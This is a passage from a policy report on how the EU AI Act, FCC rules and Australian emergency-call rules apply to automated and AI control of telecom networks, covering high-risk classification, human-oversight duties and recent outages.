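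Operators therefore benefit most from human involvement before a change and after a failure. Engineers can review the few changes that could disrupt a large part of the network, set the limits within which software acts alone, and practise recovering the network without that software. In the minutes between a change and a failure, an automatic limit will usually work better than a person watching a screen.

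### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" AI. High-risk uses include safety components for managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which covers public telecoms networks, internet exchanges, DNS services and cloud computing. The Act classes these components as high-risk because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*).

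Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this list to 2 December 2027.

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore install an AI controller in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. If the supplier updates the software every few weeks, the exemption will depend on which updates count as significant design changes.

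The Act also covers only AI, not software that simply carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to the programs behind the outages at Google, Optus, AT&T and AWS. The 2026 regulation lists expert systems, which reason from stored human knowledge, as a type of AI, so the term covers more than machine learning.

### Which network automation counts as a safety component

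Under the 2026 regulation, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second condition can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. This exclusion could cover most zero-touch software, but Article 6(1b) overrides it for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

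The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 define safety components narrowly, as those that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The rule would also apply only to operators that national authorities have designated as critical, so the same program could be high-risk at one company but not at another.

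The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* follow the same approach. They classify AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. The sleeping-cell loop, and probably Deutsche Telekom's event agent, would therefore not be high-risk. Some in the industry had expected a wider rule. TM Forum's *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act?* quotes a warning that network optimisation and network security could make operators' systems high-risk.

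The difficult case is an AI agent that can change routing in the core of a national network. Its supplier might sell it as an optimisation tool, but one wrong change could block emergency calls and lead to deaths.

In its examples from other sectors, the Commission treats an AI traffic-light controller as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It excludes a program that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because the link to harm is indirect, even though a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability. The routing agent is more like the traffic-light controller, since it acts on the network itself.

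Two other points favour leaving the agent out. First, Recital 55 describes safety components as protections that infrastructure could run without, like a fire alarm, but a network can't run without routing. Second, the list covers AI "intended to be used" as a safety component, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) equate intended use with the purpose the provider defines.

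The question remains open, but Article 6(1b) is broadly worded and legally binding, while the guidelines only interpret it. An operator would be unwise to assume that calling an agent "network optimisation" answers the question.

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's use is on the list of high-risk uses, because it can't change the system's purpose. A provider can seek an exemption by showing that the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task, but that would be hard to show for software that changes a live network. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission would assess linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

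### What the Act asks of the person in charge

Article 14, which the 2026 regulation left unchanged, requires providers to build high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. The law doesn't require them to approve every action, so an operator could comply by either monitoring the system or approving its actions, as long as the oversight suits the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The operator must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

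The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the danger of over-relying on AI. Bainbridge's argument suggests that awareness won't be enough, because people who know about the half-hour limit on attention are still subject to it.

Article 14 also refers to a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is fairly easy to define for a fire-alarm controller. For software that runs a network, the operator has to make sure that traffic keeps flowing after the software stops. In 2019, Google's network kept traffic flowing for only a few minutes after its control software stopped. A stop button that disconnected users, as AT&T's protect mode did, would be unacceptable. Meeting the safe-state requirement may therefore take more engineering than the rest of the article.

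### What American regulators ask of operators

The FCC's binding rules require mobile operators to transmit 911 calls and to report large outages, whatever the cause. In 2021, however, operators didn't have to report outages of internet service, according to the FCC's *Incident Report* (2021).

Operators largely decide for themselves how to manage changes to their networks. In its 2024 notice after AT&T's outage, the FCC only "encouraged" them to follow the industry's practices. Those practices are also mild: one recommends that operators "should consider" trying upgrades in a laboratory first, and another calls for a written plan to undo maintenance "where appropriate".

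An earlier T-Mobile outage, in June 2020, lasted more than 12 hours. The FCC concluded that the company hadn't followed recommended practices that could have prevented the outage or limited its spread, according to Fierce Network's *At least 41% of calls failed during T-Mobile’s June network outage*. Nobody can count the outages that such advice has prevented, but two national operators ignored parts of it within four years, which suggests that encouragement alone is a weak safeguard.

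On 14 January 2026, Verizon had a nationwide outage that lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, many of whose phones showed "SOS". Verizon apologised and offered a $20 credit. Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* reported that the company blamed a "software issue" and had found no sign of a cyberattack. Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Letter to Verizon* (2026) said the public still had no sufficient explanation.

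The FCC then asked the public for evidence in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). It asked whether people could reach 911, whether anyone was harmed, how emergency call centres learned of the outage and how well Verizon kept customers informed. It didn't ask what the software had done or whether a person had approved it. That is reasonable because the public couldn't know, and the FCC may have asked Verizon privately.

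The FCC's comment period closed on 16 March 2026, and the agency appears to have published no findings since. "Software issue" could mean a faulty update, a mistake by an engineer or a control loop that went wrong. The outage is therefore no evidence for or against automation, and other operators can't learn from it.

### Australia's rules on emergency calls

Australia's rules also focus on outcomes. They require operators to carry emergency calls and, after a major outage, to check on people whose calls failed. Optus paid a penalty of A$12 million because in 2023 it failed to carry some emergency calls and failed to check on some of the callers. The rules apply in the same way whether a person, a router's preset limit or an AI agent caused the failure.

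Penalizing bad outcomes has an advantage over the AI Act, because regulators don't have to decide what counts as AI or as a safety component. But a penalty comes after the harm. Large outages are also rare, so an operator with dangerous automation may go years without one, and during that time a regulator that looks only at outcomes would have no reason to intervene.

After the Optus review, the Australian Government accepted recommendations on wilting and testing that go further. They would regulate one automated function directly, by prescribing what a tower must do when it loses contact with the core and requiring proof that the function works. Such a rule applies to both conventional software and AI, but it covers only a failure that regulators have already seen.
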